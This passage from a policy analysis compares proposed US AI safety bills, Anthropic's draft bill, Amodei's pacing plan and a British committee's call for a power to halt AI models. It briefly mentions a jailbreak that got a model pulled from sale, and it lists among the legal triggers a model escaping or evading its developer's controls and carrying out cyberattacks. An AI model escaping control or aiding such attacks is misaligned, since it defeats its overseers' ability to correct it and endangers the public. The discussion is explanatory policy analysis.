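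- help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, by a model acting without meaningful human oversight;
- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order only if the risk was "present or impending". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out the procedure:

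1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close.
2. To issue a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding. This order expires after 90 days, and the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
3. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington, and from there to the appeals court.
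4. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met the conditions stated in it or the danger has passed.

A developer that defied an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is more than a third of daily revenue. The penalties in the state laws are far smaller, at about $1 million per violation.

Fable was off the market for 18 days, well within the length of a provisional order, so this procedure might not have ended the ban sooner. But it would have required Lutnick to state the basis for the restriction and what Anthropic had to do to end it, neither of which his letter explained. He would also have had to argue that the jailbreak could soon cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

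The July text would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose. They could still give a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, but a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

Anthropic's best argument in June was that other companies' models could find the same weaknesses. The July text seems to support that argument, because help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". But another clause excludes public information from the definition only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). That suggests a rival's chatbot does not count as a public source. The two clauses cover slightly different things, and a judge would have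 to reconcile them. Whether a rival's model counts will matter more often as open-weight models improve.

### The 1 March model under each bill

The developer in the earlier example has annual revenue of a little over $500 million, and its model hacks about as well as Mythos Preview did. Suppose each bill is fully in force.

Under MONITOR, the company can't start selling access that day. An independent organisation tests the model, and the government then decides whether to allow its release. If the testing and the decision each took 30 days (an invented figure), the earliest release date would be 30 April.

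Under SAFE, government evaluators would have tested the model before the company's own staff began using it, perhaps in January. By 1 March the company might know that the model met the standards, and could start selling access that day if the Secretary did not object. Testing during development could therefore shorten or remove the wait, but the company would have officials on its premises for much of the year.

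Under the July version of FRONTIER, the company publishes a report on the model's abilities and risks, and releases the model on 1 March. It doesn't need a verification organisation to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, because only "very large" developers must hire one. Those are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. This company has earned about $1.5 billion. If it has spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time, it must follow a published safety framework, hire an auditor each year to check that it does, and report catastrophic risks to the government.

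The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against this model, but would probably struggle to justify one. Anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better at hacking, so blocking this model would prevent little harm, however a court interpreted "publicly available".

The assumption that the bills are in force is generous to SAFE. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If it became law on 1 January 2027, the first 1 March with the whole system in force would be in 2029. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. If open-weight models keep improving at their recent pace, they could match the hacking skills of January 2027's closed models well before the standards applied. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also describes political institutions as slow.

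### Licensing the inspectors

The July version of FRONTIER required licences for the organisations that check developers, but not for the developers themselves. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, name its technical staff and explain its methods. Officials would have to revoke the licence if models that the organisation had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

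This gives a verifier a strong reason to report problems, even though the developer hires it. But under the July text, the verifier would apply a standard that a developer meets if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model is worth $2 billion to society and might cause a $100 billion disaster, it passes as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 in 50. Many people would find a risk just under that limit alarming. Experts may also disagree about the chance of disaster by a factor of 200, so a verifier that could lose its licence would be making the most contested judgement in the dispute.

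The sponsors tried to spare small firms by setting thresholds for the "large" tier. A developer enters it after spending $1 billion on AI over three years, an average of $333 million a year, if it also had more than $50 million in revenue over that period. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested a threshold of $1 billion in a single year. Obernolte's office said that tying coverage to large investments lets "smaller innovators" build technology instead of dealing with red tape. Because of the revenue requirement, a company with rich investors and almost no sales would be exempt, as it would under California's revenue test.

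Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. This addresses Ball's fear that a new office would extend its authority to ever smaller developers. But if dangerous models get cheaper to train and fall below the statutory thresholds, officials couldn't lower the thresholds to cover them, even though they are instructed to set each one so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk.

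### Anthropic's draft, Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge

In October Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

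Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and said it could make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic then promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The company had good reason to want a judge to decide first, after losing Fable on the basis of a letter. But even a quick hearing could take days, and a serious jailbreak can spread in hours.

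Dario Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company that developed two such models a year would wait 120 to 180 days in total. Amodei opposes a general pause.

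David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Their support is compatible with Sacks's charge, because all four men run leading AI companies and Stigler would expect established firms to agree on rules that keep newcomers out. It may still be evidence that the plan isn't meant to help Anthropic beat its competitors.

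On the whole, the charge fits this plan poorly, judging by its terms, which are better evidence than who supports it. The waiting period would mainly affect the leading companies, because it applies only after a company builds a much stronger model, and their competitors could use the time to catch up. Evaluators and assessments have fixed costs, though a law could exempt small developers. The power to block training is the part most likely to hurt a newcomer, which may have money for only one large training run and no older model to sell.

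Anthropic's October draft is better evidence of self-interest. It would have narrowed the power to block a model and overridden some state laws. Both changes suit a company that sells frontier models, though they would also have benefited other developers. Hashim complained that Anthropic wanted too little regulation, while Sacks complained that it wanted so much that others would suffer.

The White House's SI Force, a task force on "super intelligence", gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Congress has passed no law requiring these auditors, so a company that misses the deadline cannot be sure whether officials would use some other power against it, as they did in June. A company in a hurry may also pick a firm it already knows, which could make the audit less independent.

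### Britain considers a power to stop

The AI Security Institute can test a new model before release only if the developer agrees. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, asked the government to change this. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and of a power to restrict or halt their deployment.

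The committee pointed out that when a company and the institute disagree about a model's safety, cooperation does not guarantee action, and the company's view prevails. The committee wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to have the final say on which risks society should accept. It also wanted developers to produce evidence of safety before release. If an official had to accept that evidence, this would be a permission requirement rather than just a rule that developers submit it.

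Jonathan Reynolds refused on the government's behalf. Whatever the government's reasons, there is a practical case for refusing. The committee accepts that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. A power to stop could keep a service off the British market, but it could not have prevented anyone from publishing the weights of Kimi K3. Companies might also delay or skip a British launch to avoid the process.

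This case is weaker against a right of access, because testing a model doesn't deprive British customers of it, and the institute's results are useful even when Britain can't stop the release. Much of what the public knew about Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from the institute's tests. At present, a developer can stop cooperating with the institute at any time.

Pressure from Washington could also limit it. The US government has asked to test models before the institute does. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and the Americans take the full 30 days allowed by the June order. If the institute has to wait for them to finish and also needs 30 days, it finishes on 30 April. The company must then either delay its launch by a month or release the model before the institute has finished testing it.

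The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time. They did so in July, when the institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights. A British right of access would strengthen the institute's case for taking part from the start, though a company might then face conflicting demands from the two governments. The committee is collecting evidence on an international convention on AI safety, which Britain could promote when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The order of testing would be one of the easier points to agree on in such a convention.

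### Would a narrow power to block answer the objections?

A middle position between leaving release to the developer and requiring approval every time would let developers release models without asking. The government could stop a release for a limited time under published criteria, but would have to defend the decision in court. The July version of FRONTIER comes closest. SAFE's sponsors also describe a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

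Such a power would avoid most of the delay that critics complain about, because only blocked models have to wait. If officials blocked one model in 50 for 45 days, the average delay would be less than a day per model, compared with 30 days if they reviewed every model for a month. A blocked developer could still lose a lot of money. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, and the July text sets no limit on renewals. At the $300 million a month in Loesel's example, 135 days would cost the developer $1.35 billion.

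Newcomers would do better than under a licence, since most would never pay for a review. But a block would hurt a newcomer more than a large company. The small firm in the earlier example, with $15 million in the bank, could survive a 45-day order, but a 135-day order would use up $13.5 million of that.

The complaint about a "moving target" is partly answered. The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion is public, but a developer cannot measure its model against it the way it can count computing operations. The developer has to predict what officials will regard as imminent. If officials do act, the developer at least learns why and what it must change.

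The bill responds more fully to Ball's fear that a regulator will outgrow its purpose, at least until Congress changes the law. A Secretary who wanted to block a model because it competed with teachers would have to find that it risked mass casualties or huge damage, and then defend that finding before a judge.

The power would also have a good chance of being upheld in court if judges treated releasing a model as speech. Of Mark and Scher's four safeguards, the July procedure provides court review and puts the burden of justification on the government, and it includes serious attempts to provide the other two. A licence like MONITOR's would need the same safeguards for every model, including harmless ones.

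Officials could still use the power as leverage. An official who can block a model for 45 days can informally ask a company to wait, and the company may comply to avoid a public order. The July text would require the Secretary to send Congress a copy of each order, but that requirement would not cover threats. Congress could reduce this problem by making officials record and report every request to delay a release, though no procedure would help a company that is afraid to complain.

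The power would also do little about open-weight models. It could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and it would come too late to stop an American one unless officials knew of the danger before release. The July text treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment, but the developer could publish its report at the same time as the weights, giving officials no warning. A short notice period before weights are released would fix this.

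Supporters of licensing object that the power to block may come too late for closed models too. A model with a 1 in 200 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster has an expected harm of $500 million, but nobody may ever be able to show that the disaster is imminent. If no one has to test the model before release, officials may not learn of the danger until someone exploits it. A licensing agency could refuse the model because of the risk alone. A government with only a narrow power to block would have to deal with such risks through published duties, such as compulsory testing and a minimum safety standard, but FRONTIER sets no binding standard.
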